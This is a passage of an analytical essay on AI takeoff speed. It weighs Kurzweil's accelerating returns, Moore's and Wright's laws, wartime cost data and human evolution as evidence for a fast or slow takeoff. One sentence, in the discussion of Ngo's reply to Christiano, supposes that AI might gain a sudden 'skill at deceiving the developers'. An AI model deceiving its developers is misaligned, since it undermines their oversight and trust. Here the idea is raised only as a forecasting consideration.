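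The Forecast test is the only one not yet applied to his argument, and national statistics may take a long time to show the result. An automated part of the economy that grows 50% a year adds half a percentage point to total growth when it makes up a hundredth of output, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. Once it makes up a tenth, it adds five points. If the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year, the automated part takes about six years to grow from a hundredth of output to a tenth.

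## Moore's law, Wright's law and the law of accelerating returns

Figures for computer chips measure technological progress much more precisely than economic statistics do. In the mid-1970s Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, and engineers kept up roughly that pace for decades. People who forecast AI often use this trend, known as Moore's law, to predict when machines will have the computing power of a human brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats it as one example of a law that covers all of evolution.

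### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the methods for creating the next, so the stages get faster. His clearest example is computers. Engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper, he explains on the website Edge, but now they choose a few high-level settings and software works out twelve levels of detail. In a second feedback loop, people spend more on improving computers as computers become more useful. Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

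No single technology can keep this up. Each follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then fast progress, then a plateau as the method reaches its limits. Engineers then switch to a new method, and the next S-curve is steeper. By Kurzweil's count, the integrated circuits that Moore's law describes were the fifth method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 famous machines of the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

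Kurzweil's argument is weakest at the switch from one method to the next. Every S-curve levels off for a physical reason, but the feedback loop doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready. Engineers found a successor four times in a row in computing, but not in airliners, which carry passengers no faster today than in 1960. Kurzweil chose a technology that had kept improving, so its record overstates how reliably successors appear.

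He uses the law to make several predictions. Moore's law would end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and another method would take over. He expects AI to reach human level in 2029. He says the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He appears to credit each decade with the rate reached at its end, which gives 20 years of progress for the first decade, 40 for the second and 20,460 in all. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000. It is unclear what a "year of progress" measures, since there is no common unit for advances as different as the printing press and penicillin.

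Kurzweil later extended the law back to the Big Bang. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he puts the first chemical structures, life, brains and technology on a single curve that leads to the Singularity, a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. He calls this merger our "destiny". Many critics have said this is closer to religion than science.

### Coal, thought and the year 2025

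The American historian Henry Adams was a predecessor of Kurzweil. In 1904, as Fisher and Severini recount, Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal output was doubling. He later applied it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Henry Adams calculated that thought would reach its limit in 1921. He believed that the length of each phase of thought, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years, so the electrical phase should last about 17 years and the final phase about 4. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would last 20 and about 4.5 years, and the limit would come around 2025.

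The square root shows that the method is unsound, because the result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years. The choice of unit can't change the speed of a real process. Coal output also hasn't doubled every decade since 1900. That would have multiplied it several thousandfold by now, but it has grown a little over tenfold. Better engines get more work from each ton, but they account for only a small part of the difference.

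Kurzweil has far more data than Adams, but his longest chart has a similar problem. It plots major events in the history of life and technology, with how long ago each one happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as acceleration. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that many of the early events were chosen arbitrarily.

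In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked the key events himself by plotting fifteen lists made by other people, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. They produced much the same line. This is a fair answer to that charge, but it doesn't deal with a bias that all fifteen lists could share, which is that people remember more of the recent past. Suppose a historian lists one great event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million years ago and so on. The gaps are 900 million years, 90 million years and 9 million years, and the points form a perfect line. The writer Kevin Kelly noted that a chart of this kind always points to the time when it is drawn. A scholar in 1500 could have made one that showed history reaching its climax in 1500.

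This objection largely doesn't apply to the chip data, because anyone can check a computer's speed and price. The evidence for acceleration in computing is therefore much better than the evidence for acceleration across all of history since the Big Bang.

### A question about faster engineers

One of Kurzweil's graphs showed a $1,000 computer reaching the computing power of one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same trend. When they first met, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why chips should still improve at the same yearly rate as before once minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain were designing them.

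Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that better chips might get harder to design at the same rate as the designers improved, so that the two effects cancelled out. Kurzweil was answering on the spot, and Yudkowsky allows that he may have changed his mind since. His answer also fits badly with his own essay, in which he imagines scientists who think a thousand times faster and do a thousand years of work in one year.

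Yudkowsky's own view, as in his debate with Hanson, is that the pace depends on the engineers. He offers a deliberately naive extrapolation in the opposite direction. Human researchers double the speed of computers in 18 months. Let the researchers run on those computers. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after takes 4.5, and the total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

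at which point speed is infinite. Here the researchers move to new hardware only when a doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, the infinity would arrive after 26 months.

Yudkowsky doesn't believe the number, but he thinks the calculation, despite its errors, contains a hint that progress should outpace the old trend. An opponent might answer that transistor counts are the only thing anyone has measured, and that "difficulty" and "knowledge" are inventions. Yudkowsky replies with an extreme case. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It's hard to believe that such minds would still need 18 months to develop their next chip.

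But thinking is only part of making a chip. Factories take years to build, and test wafers take weeks to process. The table shows how much the outcome depends on assumptions about these delays and about difficulty. In every row, the researchers' speed doubles when chip speed doubles.

| Assumption | First four doublings (months) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling needs twice as much thought as the last | 18, 18, 18, 18 | Moore's law continues unchanged |
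| Each needs the same amount of thought, and nothing else takes time | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | Infinite speed after 36 months |
| Each needs 15% more thought than the last | 18, 10.4, 6, 3.4 | Infinite speed after about 42 months |
| Each needs the same thought, plus 6 months of physical work that nobody can speed up | 18, 12, 9, 7.5 | Doubling time settles at 6 months |

The first row shows Kurzweil's answer, which requires difficulty to rise at exactly one rate. He gave no reason why it should. The second row shows Yudkowsky's sum. The last row may have the most realistic shape. With 6 months of fixed physical work, progress stays exponential but ends up three times as fast as before, which is a considerable speed-up without an explosion. With 12 months, it would end up only 1.5 times as fast.

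### The research behind each doubling

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates how fast the difficulty rose. They added up the main semiconductor companies' research spending and divided it by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Chip density grew about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the start.

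Chip companies kept Moore's law a straight line on a logarithmic graph by hiring more people every year. If they had frozen their research budgets in 1971, the line should have bent downwards. A reader who sees only the graph might think that chips improve by themselves, or that each doubling is as easy as the last.

The figures also provide a test of Kurzweil's answer. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is about 7% a year, so with density doubling every two years, each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before (the third row of the table). If each doubling had taken twice as much research as the last, the industry would have needed about three million times as many researchers by 2014. Carl Shulman made a similar point to Yudkowsky, remarking that Intel does not employ 343 million people. On this evidence, difficulty rose far too slowly to cancel out the gain from researchers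 whose speed doubled with every generation of chips.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 15%. Research spending pays for laboratories and equipment as well as thought, and faster minds supply only the thought. The figure is also an average over four decades, and the next doublings may be much harder. Yudkowsky argues that it would be an odd coincidence if chips suddenly became harder to improve just as AI began to design them. But this is less odd than it looks, because the size of atoms limits how small chip components can get, regardless of AI, and engineers have been approaching that limit in the same years in which AI started to help with research.

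Moore's law may also have been partly a plan. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". Yudkowsky suggests in a footnote that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep to the expected schedule, which would explain why the trend stayed so smooth while the underlying problems got harder in fits and starts. If so, companies with much faster researchers could choose to keep the old schedule and save money, at least until a competitor moved faster.

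### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed a different regularity in 1936. He found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists now apply his idea to all sorts of products. *Wright's law* relates the cost of a unit to *cumulative production*, the number of units ever made, while Moore's law in its general form relates cost to the date. With *y* for cost, *t* for time and *x* for cumulative production:

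Moore: y = B e^(−mt)

Wright: y = C x^(−w)

The usual explanation of Wright's law is learning by doing. Workers and managers find better ways to make a thing by making it. If Wright's law is right, a government can make solar panels cheap by buying a lot of them early. It would have no such reason to buy early if their price depended only on the date.

The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Moore's law and Wright's law look the same whenever production grows exponentially.

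1. Let cumulative production grow at a steady rate *g*, so that x = A e^(gt).
2. Solve for time: t = ln(x/A) / g.
3. Put this into Moore's equation. The result is y = C x^(−m/g), where the constant C absorbs A and B.

That is Wright's law with w = m/g. For example, suppose the number of solar panels ever made doubles every three years and their cost falls by 10% a year, or 27% over three years. The data then fit both the claim that cost falls by 27% every three years and the claim that it falls by 27% with every doubling of production, and no amount of data from this period can show which claim identifies the cause.

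A more serious problem for Wright's law, which William Nordhaus raised in 2014, is that falling costs can cause production to grow, rather than the reverse. Suppose that experience has no effect on cost, which falls by 5% a year for unrelated reasons. Demand would grow by 5% a year anyway, and lower prices add another 5%. Production then grows by 10% a year while cost falls by 5%, and in a plot of one against the other, each doubling of production will seem to reduce cost by 29%.

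### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Moore's law, Wright's law and four others on past data. They collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested the laws by *hindcasting*, which meant fitting each law to the data up to some past year, forecasting later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible pair of starting and target years gave them 37,745 forecast errors to analyse.

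| Law | What cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a one-year lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse, mainly over long periods |
| Goddard | Production in the current year (economies of scale) | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worse over long periods |
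| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors; dropped from the ranking |

The laws that combine two causes predicted poorly because they had an extra parameter to fit. Nordhaus's law, for example, fitted past data well but predicted new data badly. Because production was growing exponentially, time and cumulative production rose together, so the fit could split the effect between them almost arbitrarily.

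All five ranked laws had errors of similar size. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The technologies differed from one another about ten times as much as the laws did. Sahal's formula explains why the leading laws were so close, since production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case and the measured values of *w* lay close to *m*/*g*. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and that when one forecast too high, the other usually did too.

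The comparison also slightly favored Wright's law, which predicts cost from the level of production. The test used the true production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Moore's law avoids this problem because it predicts cost from the date alone.

### Wartime production

To separate the laws, economists need a case such as the Second World War, in which production stopped growing exponentially for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses records of American military production from the war. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting, and as an official review board put it in 1943, "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Cheaper tanks therefore did not cause the surge in tank orders, which largely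 rules out reverse causation, from lower costs to higher production. Orders also levelled off and fell during the war, so experience no longer grew exponentially with time.

An armoured car made by Ford shows the idea. Monthly production peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car went on falling. This counts against economies of scale, since the factory was making fewer cars, but it fits both learning and a simple trend over time. To divide the credit between those two, the three economists compared many products whose experience grew at different speeds, using the equation

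monthly change in log cost = −a − b × (monthly change in log experience)

Here *a* is progress that comes with time regardless of what the factory does, and *b* is the effect of experience. They estimated both in three datasets.

| Data | Cost fall per doubling of experience, ignoring time | The same, allowing for time | Share of total decline due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
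| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% |

In the first row, for instance, labour hours fell by 6.6% a month, of which the time trend accounts for 2.2 points and growing experience for 4.4. Across the three data sets, experience and time contributed about equally. Wright was right that production lowers costs, but ignoring time would have overstated the effect, nearly doubling it in the case of unit costs.

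The result for contract prices is the shakiest. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience vanished, although the margin of error was wide. They also left out the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing and whose prices rose during the war. They had to estimate the factories' pre-war production for unit costs and contract prices, and did not account for it for labour hours. Other plausible assumptions often raise the share due to time, up to about 70%. They had no product-level data on research spending, which was growing quickly and may also have lowered costs.

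In this study, the measured effect of experience also includes the effects of anything that grew along with it, such as new machinery. An earlier study of the Liberty cargo ships found that much of the shipyards' apparent learning came from better equipment. Another researcher found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped improving when production of the B-17 bomber slowed down, which is hard to explain if productivity depends only on cumulative production. The war shows that a surge in orders can make products cheaper, but not how, and the mechanism differs a great deal from one product to another.

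### How the laws do on the five tests

| Law | Cause | Intervention | Other evidence | Forecast | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Kurzweil | Partly passes | Fails | Weak | Fails so far | Partly passes |
| Moore | Fails on its own | Fails | Partly passes | Passes | Partly passes |
| Wright | Partly passes | Partly passes | Passes | Passes narrowly | Weak |

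Kurzweil's explanation is partly causal, because better computers do help people design better computers. But he never measured how much they help, and his dates don't change if the engineers get faster or the money runs out. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. In that year a leading graphics card cost about $1,600, close to $1,000 in 2001 money, and managed about 8 × 10¹³ in standard arithmetic, some 250 times fewer. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI systems can use narrows the gap to about thirtyfold. A constant doubling every year, the rate he gave for 2001, would also have been too high but closer, so the extra acceleration made his forecast worse. Growth in computing power did accelerate over the twentieth century as a whole, as other researchers have confirmed, so he described the past more accurately than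 the next two decades.

Moore's law is nearly the opposite case, since it identifies no cause but has a good forecasting record. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which researchers fitted it to transistor counts up to 2014 and forecast the next four years. Every actual figure fell within the predicted range. Similar exponential declines in cost appear in many unrelated technologies, which is some evidence that the pattern is real. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses 53 of these technologies to estimate how far such forecasts tend to stray, so forecasters can attach a realistic margin of error. But even the most regular trend holds only under certain conditions. Single-processor speed stopped following its own version of Moore's law around 2004 because faster chips ran too hot, so a forecast that extended that trend would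 have been badly off within a few years, even though transistor counts kept rising.

Adding the research figures to Moore's law brings it closer to an explanation. We can then predict what should happen if research budgets stop growing, or if AI multiplies the number of researchers. Those predictions need to be tested separately, since nobody has yet cut the budgets or run a chip company staffed by AI.

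Wright's law does best on the Intervention test, because costs responded when a war changed production. Its users still can't say in advance which products' costs will respond strongly. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports that forecasts based on Wright's and Moore's laws predicted slower falls in cost than occurred for six energy technologies, as did the experts.

In the earlier solar panel example, costs fall by 10% a year and cumulative production doubles every three years. If a boom halved that doubling time, costs would still fall by 10% a year under Moore's law, but by 19% under Wright's law. If experience accounts for half the decline, as it roughly did in the war, the figure is about 15%. The same reasoning applies to the current rush to build AI chips, although nobody has measured the share for chips in this way. It suggests that spending more on hardware will make computing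 costs fall faster, but by less than Wright's law alone would imply.

The other half, the part credited to time, was outside the control of any one wartime factory, but it came from people's work in other industries and in laboratories. AI that sped up research generally would therefore speed up this half too. Estimating how much faster a mind can get, and how much more research it would then do, requires evidence about minds, and the only record of minds improving by a large factor is the evolution of our own.

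## The evolution of human intelligence

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived six or seven million years ago. Fewer than 300,000 chimpanzees now remain in the wild, and people decide whether to cut down the forests these animals live in. Many who expect a fast takeoff treat this gap in power as their best historical evidence, because it came from a change in minds.

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and natural selection had only a few million years to make them different.
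2. Human brains are three or four times larger, with much the same layout.
3. Humans have vastly more power over the world.
4. So a modest change to a brain can bring a very large gain in ability.
5. AI developers can make modest changes quickly, for instance by training a network three times larger, so AI may also gain a great deal of ability in a short time.

The argument uses chimpanzees in place of the common ancestor, whose brain was probably about the same size as theirs. Step 4 assumes that the change in the brain gave humans their power, and step 5 assumes the same relation holds in AI. Yudkowsky was cautious when he used the comparison in 2008. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he wrote that the gap "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, beyond which a machine becomes far more powerful.

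### Yudkowsky's figures

| Quantity | Yudkowsky's figure | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain size relative to a chimpanzee's | about 4 times | about 3.4 times by volume, 3 times by number of neurons |
| Shared DNA | 95% | almost 99% where the two genomes line up, but a good part of them doesn't line up one to one |
| Brain's share of the body's energy | about 20% | about 20% at rest |
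| Correlation between brain size and IQ among people | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |
| Generations since the two lines split | a few hundred thousand | about 250,000 |

None of these corrections weakens the argument, and a smaller difference in brain size makes the outcome more surprising. The DNA percentage is weak evidence either way, because much of our DNA has little effect, while a change to one gene that controls brain growth can matter a lot.

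In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky concludes that human and ape intelligence differ mostly because of how the brain processes information, rather than its size. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, he argues, so if a scaled-up ape brain were enough to make a human, humans should have appeared much sooner. An experiment on guppies supports his premise but weakens his conclusion. Researchers in Sweden bred some fish for large brains and others for small ones, and after two generations the brains differed by about 9% relative to body size. The large-brained females did better on a test of learning with numbers, but the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young. Ancestral human brains may therefore have grown slowly because they needed a lot of energy, and not because size mattered little.

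His argument about energy is stronger. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less tissue. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and free the energy for something else. Human brains grew instead, so better design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. This counts against the view that each step up in intelligence needs ten times more hardware than the last, because our ancestors went up several steps while their brains grew less than fourfold.

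Yudkowsky also uses a standard result from genetics to estimate a limit on how much redesign took place. If a mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, it has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of *N*, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but those that depend on earlier ones have to spread more or less in sequence, and there has been time for fewer than 300 in sequence since the split. So the human brain is unlikely to contain a long chain of new parts, each built on the one before.

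The fossil record shows brain size rising steadily or slightly faster over time, but the improvements weren't necessarily easy to find. Stronger selection for intelligence could have kept brain size rising even as each improvement got harder. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably became stronger as our ancestors competed more by their wits, but he thinks there is little room for this explanation, partly because other species should then have nearly caught up with us. But some did, including Neanderthals, who had brains at least as large as ours, used fire, made complex tools and died out only about 40,000 years ago.

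### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) accepts that human power grew abruptly but denies that AI will repeat the pattern. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, although the economy would be growing faster than it ever has.

He replies that natural selection favored chimpanzees that were good at finding food, winning mates and keeping allies. Inventing things and passing on knowledge mattered much less to a chimpanzee's success, so simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at both, but there was no pressure to make them. Passing on knowledge also benefits the group more than the individual who teaches it, and selection acts mostly on individuals. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to help individuals reproduce, they could improve very quickly.

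In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah illustrates the idea with a student who, after years of studying physics, needs abstract algebra for a project and learns it in a few weeks. The student's algebra improves suddenly, while their physics improved steadily over the years. Christiano expects AI to improve steadily, like the student's physics, because developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. If some general ability makes AI much more useful, he expects developers to build a poor version of it as soon as they can and then improve it.

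He also puts a limit on how much we can learn from the human case. Suppose we think there was a one in three chance that shifting selection would produce a jump like ours even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. Then the jump we observe is at most three times as likely in a world where intelligence improves in leaps as in one where it improves smoothly. Someone who initially gave the world of leaps a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) can raise that to at most 43% (odds of 3 to 4). According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

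The reply works only if developers aim at the right abilities. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo doubts that they always will. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a pessimistic book about them, and a neglected idea can have a larger effect when someone tries it later on much faster computers. Developers also can't train a system directly on "usefulness". They train it on things they can measure and hope the skills carry over, so the abilities they care about may improve in jumps as side effects. Christiano allows that this happens within a single training run but says it hasn't happened to the field as a whole. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't rule out jumps in abilities that nobody is aiming for, such as skill at deceiving the developers.

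### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano in 2021. He agreed that progress should look somewhat different when people select for general ability on purpose, but argued that natural selection didn't favour nuclear engineers among humans either. It favoured people who could chip stone axes and outwit their neighbours, and the same brains could later build reactors. He concluded that some fairly small change to an ape brain must open up a huge range of new tasks, whatever selection favoured. He saw no reason why AI developers couldn't come across a similar change. He also complained that Christiano had explained away the one relevant case and then gone back to assuming that progress is smooth.

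This is a good answer to the claim that shifting selection makes the human case irrelevant. But it shows only that a small change with large effects exists, not how useful the systems just before that change would be. It also attributes everything humans went on to do to the brain, though nobody could have built a reactor in 50,000 BC, however intelligent they were. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for nearly all that time they were few in number and made tools of stone, wood and bone.

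### The same event read both ways

Ngo asked why other animals never developed anything like human culture, and gave rough probabilities to three explanations. He put 40% on culture being of little use until a species is close to human level in other respects, and 15% on cultural skills being too complex for less intelligent animals to acquire. Under either explanation, a system can gain an important new ability quickly once it has the others, which favours a fast takeoff. He put the remaining 45% on culture being useful but not selected for, which favours Christiano's view.

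Ngo asked whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and his readers disagreed about which answer supported a fast takeoff. One commenter thought a "no" did, because it would mean humans had crossed a sharp threshold. Shah thought a "yes" did, because there should then also be simple changes that greatly improve AI. Both readings make sense. To choose between them, we need to know why the human case turned out as it did.

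### More neurons of the same kind

Humans may be more intelligent than other apes simply because they have a larger version of the same kind of brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect in a primate brain of that size. Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion. On this account, a threefold increase was enough to produce human intelligence, and the argument carries over to AI if ability rises just as steeply when networks get larger.

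The long-finned pilot whale is a problem for this account because, by one count, it has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a human. The comparison isn't decisive, since researchers used different counting methods and an animal without hands can't show whether it could invent tools. But a large number of neurons is evidently not enough to produce a civilisation. Human brains also differ from chimpanzee brains in more than size. For example, the bundle of fibres connecting the main language areas is larger in humans and reaches further.

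In AI, researchers can vary a model's size while holding much else constant. The Chinese company Alibaba did this with its Qwen3 models in 2025. The basic versions got the following scores on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

| Size (billions of adjustable numbers) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 53% | 63% | 73% | 77% | 81% | 84% |

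Nearly every step at least doubles the size of the network, but no step brings a gain comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. An average over many subjects can hide jumps in particular skills, and the exam has a maximum score, which limits the gains it can show. Still, if the human leap came from adding more units of the same kind, AI should improve about as smoothly as developers add computing power. Progress could be fast if they add it quickly.

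### A new capacity

Humans may instead have gained an ability that other apes lack altogether. Yudkowsky has suggested reflection, the ability to think about one's own thoughts. Others propose a grammar that lets phrases nest inside other phrases without limit. Ngo points out that no other species has even a simple language, although parrots can pronounce words well.

For this account to support a fast takeoff, today's AI systems must still lack the crucial ability, and a small change must be enough to supply it. Progress might then look ordinary until that change and be very fast afterwards. Past scores would give little warning, because they would all come from systems without the ability. But if AI systems already have the ability, the human leap gives us no reason to expect another.

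Step-by-step reasoning looked like a candidate for such an ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it made by further training an existing language model on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero learned to write out long chains of reasoning and check its own work, and its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The network stayed the same size, and the extra training took about 4% as much computing time as training the original model. So a modest change to an AI system can bring a large gain, much as Yudkowsky would expect.

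But the score climbed over thousands of training steps, and the gain was larger on some tasks than on others. R1, the finished model, got about 80% on the same competition, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's earlier chat model. On short factual questions it got 30%, compared with 25%. The smaller gain is not surprising, since reasoning is of limited help with facts a model never learned, but R1's improvement is still narrower than the one Yudkowsky attributes to early humans.

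### Language and accumulated culture

The remaining explanation is that individual humans aren't much cleverer than other apes but are far better at learning from one another. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same puzzles to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. On puzzles about space, quantity and cause, both groups got about 68% right. On puzzles that involved learning from others or reading their intentions, the children got about 74% and the chimpanzees about 36%. The test may have favoured the children because the experimenters were human, and it doesn't show how adults would compare.

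Gradual improvement in the ability to learn from others can have a sharp effect. Suppose each generation copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out the first time a generation copies it wrong. The skill then lasts 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average.

| Chance of copying a skill correctly | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generations the skill lasts | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

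If the group invents one new skill in each generation, the last row is also the number of skills it ends up with. Going from 90% to 95% doubles that number, and going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. Ngo cites simulations by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland that show a similar pattern. One reader objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house, so they wouldn't all start to last at the same time and the total would rise more gradually.

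Chimpanzees also have some ability to copy skills from one another. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported giving 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a puzzle box, which none of them solved in three months. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups to use it, 14 others learned to use it too. The difference between humans and chimpanzees in how well they copy may therefore be one of degree.

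This account also explains better than the other two why the great increases in human power came long after the brain reached its present size, as populations grew and knowledge built up. It fits the Tasmanians' loss of skills too, since their brains were no different from anyone else's.

The account's implications for AI are less clear. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (a "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities), Quintin Pope argues that human progress accelerated so sharply because culture began to preserve what individuals learned during their lives. Other animals also learn a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Preserving this learning gave humans a resource perhaps a billion times greater than the one that had driven progress before. Pope sees no comparable untapped resource in AI. Language models already benefit from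 human culture because they are trained on much of what humans have written. Reusing the computing power spent on earlier models wouldn't help much either, because each new model takes far more than the last. If each takes ten times as much, for example, all the earlier models together used only about 11% of the computing power that the newest one needs.

Pope's argument is convincing for knowledge that humans have already written down, but weaker for what AI systems discover themselves. The agents of 2025 generally didn't change their own networks as they worked, so most of what they learned on a task was lost when the task ended, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. They could write notes for later copies, and software copies notes perfectly, but a later copy still has to find the right note and use it well. If developers learn to combine the experience of millions of copies,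 AI could begin to accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. METR's disputed estimates for Anthropic are early evidence that one generation of systems helps build the next, but that help still passes through human researchers.

### What each account implies

| What caused the human leap | What must be true of AI for it to happen again | How progress would look |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Ability rises steeply with network size | As smooth as the growth in computing power |
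| A new capacity | Current systems lack it, and a small change supplies it | Ordinary at first, then a sudden jump |
| Accumulated culture | Systems start to keep and share what they discover | Smooth while they learn from human writing, then faster as they build on their own work |

On its own, the comparison between humans and chimpanzees fails the Cause test because it fits every row. "A small change had a large effect" describes what happened without explaining why. A forecaster who already expects sudden progress can choose the middle row, and one who already expects smooth progress can choose the top row, without getting any fact about apes wrong.

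Accumulated culture has the best support under the Other evidence test. Besides the difference between humans and chimpanzees, it fits the late arrival of human power and the loss of skills in Tasmania. The explanation is probably incomplete, since culture depends on brains that can learn language, and a larger brain or a new capacity may have made that possible. It also partly passes the Cause test, because AI systems already learn from human culture but have only begun to build one of their own. On balance, human evolution gives little reason to expect a leap from the next threefold increase in computing power, but more reason to watch how much AI systems learn from one another.

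Christiano's reply names a cause, the difference between what natural selection favoured and what developers want. But it only removes an argument for sudden progress, and doesn't show that progress will be smooth. To argue that it will be, he relies on the history of technology, where he thinks people usually build a slightly worse version of an invention before a good one. Unlike a claim based on the rise of humans, this one can be checked against hundreds of cases.

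## Electricity and the record of sudden jumps in other technologies

People who doubt a fast takeoff often point out that even the best inventions took decades to change the economy, usually citing the electric motor. Others, such as Christiano, point out that most technologies improve in small steps. But a technology's spread and its improvement are separate processes, so we may learn little about one from evidence about the other.

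### Factory electrification

Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and about two years later electric motors were driving factory machinery, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Steam remained the main source of power in American factories for more than three decades afterward. The table's shares up to 1914 are calculated from Atack and Bateman's horsepower figures in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. The last two shares come from David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

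| Year | Electric motors' share of horsepower in American factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1914 | 39% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Productivity growth picked up even later. For about thirty years, American manufacturers' output from a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

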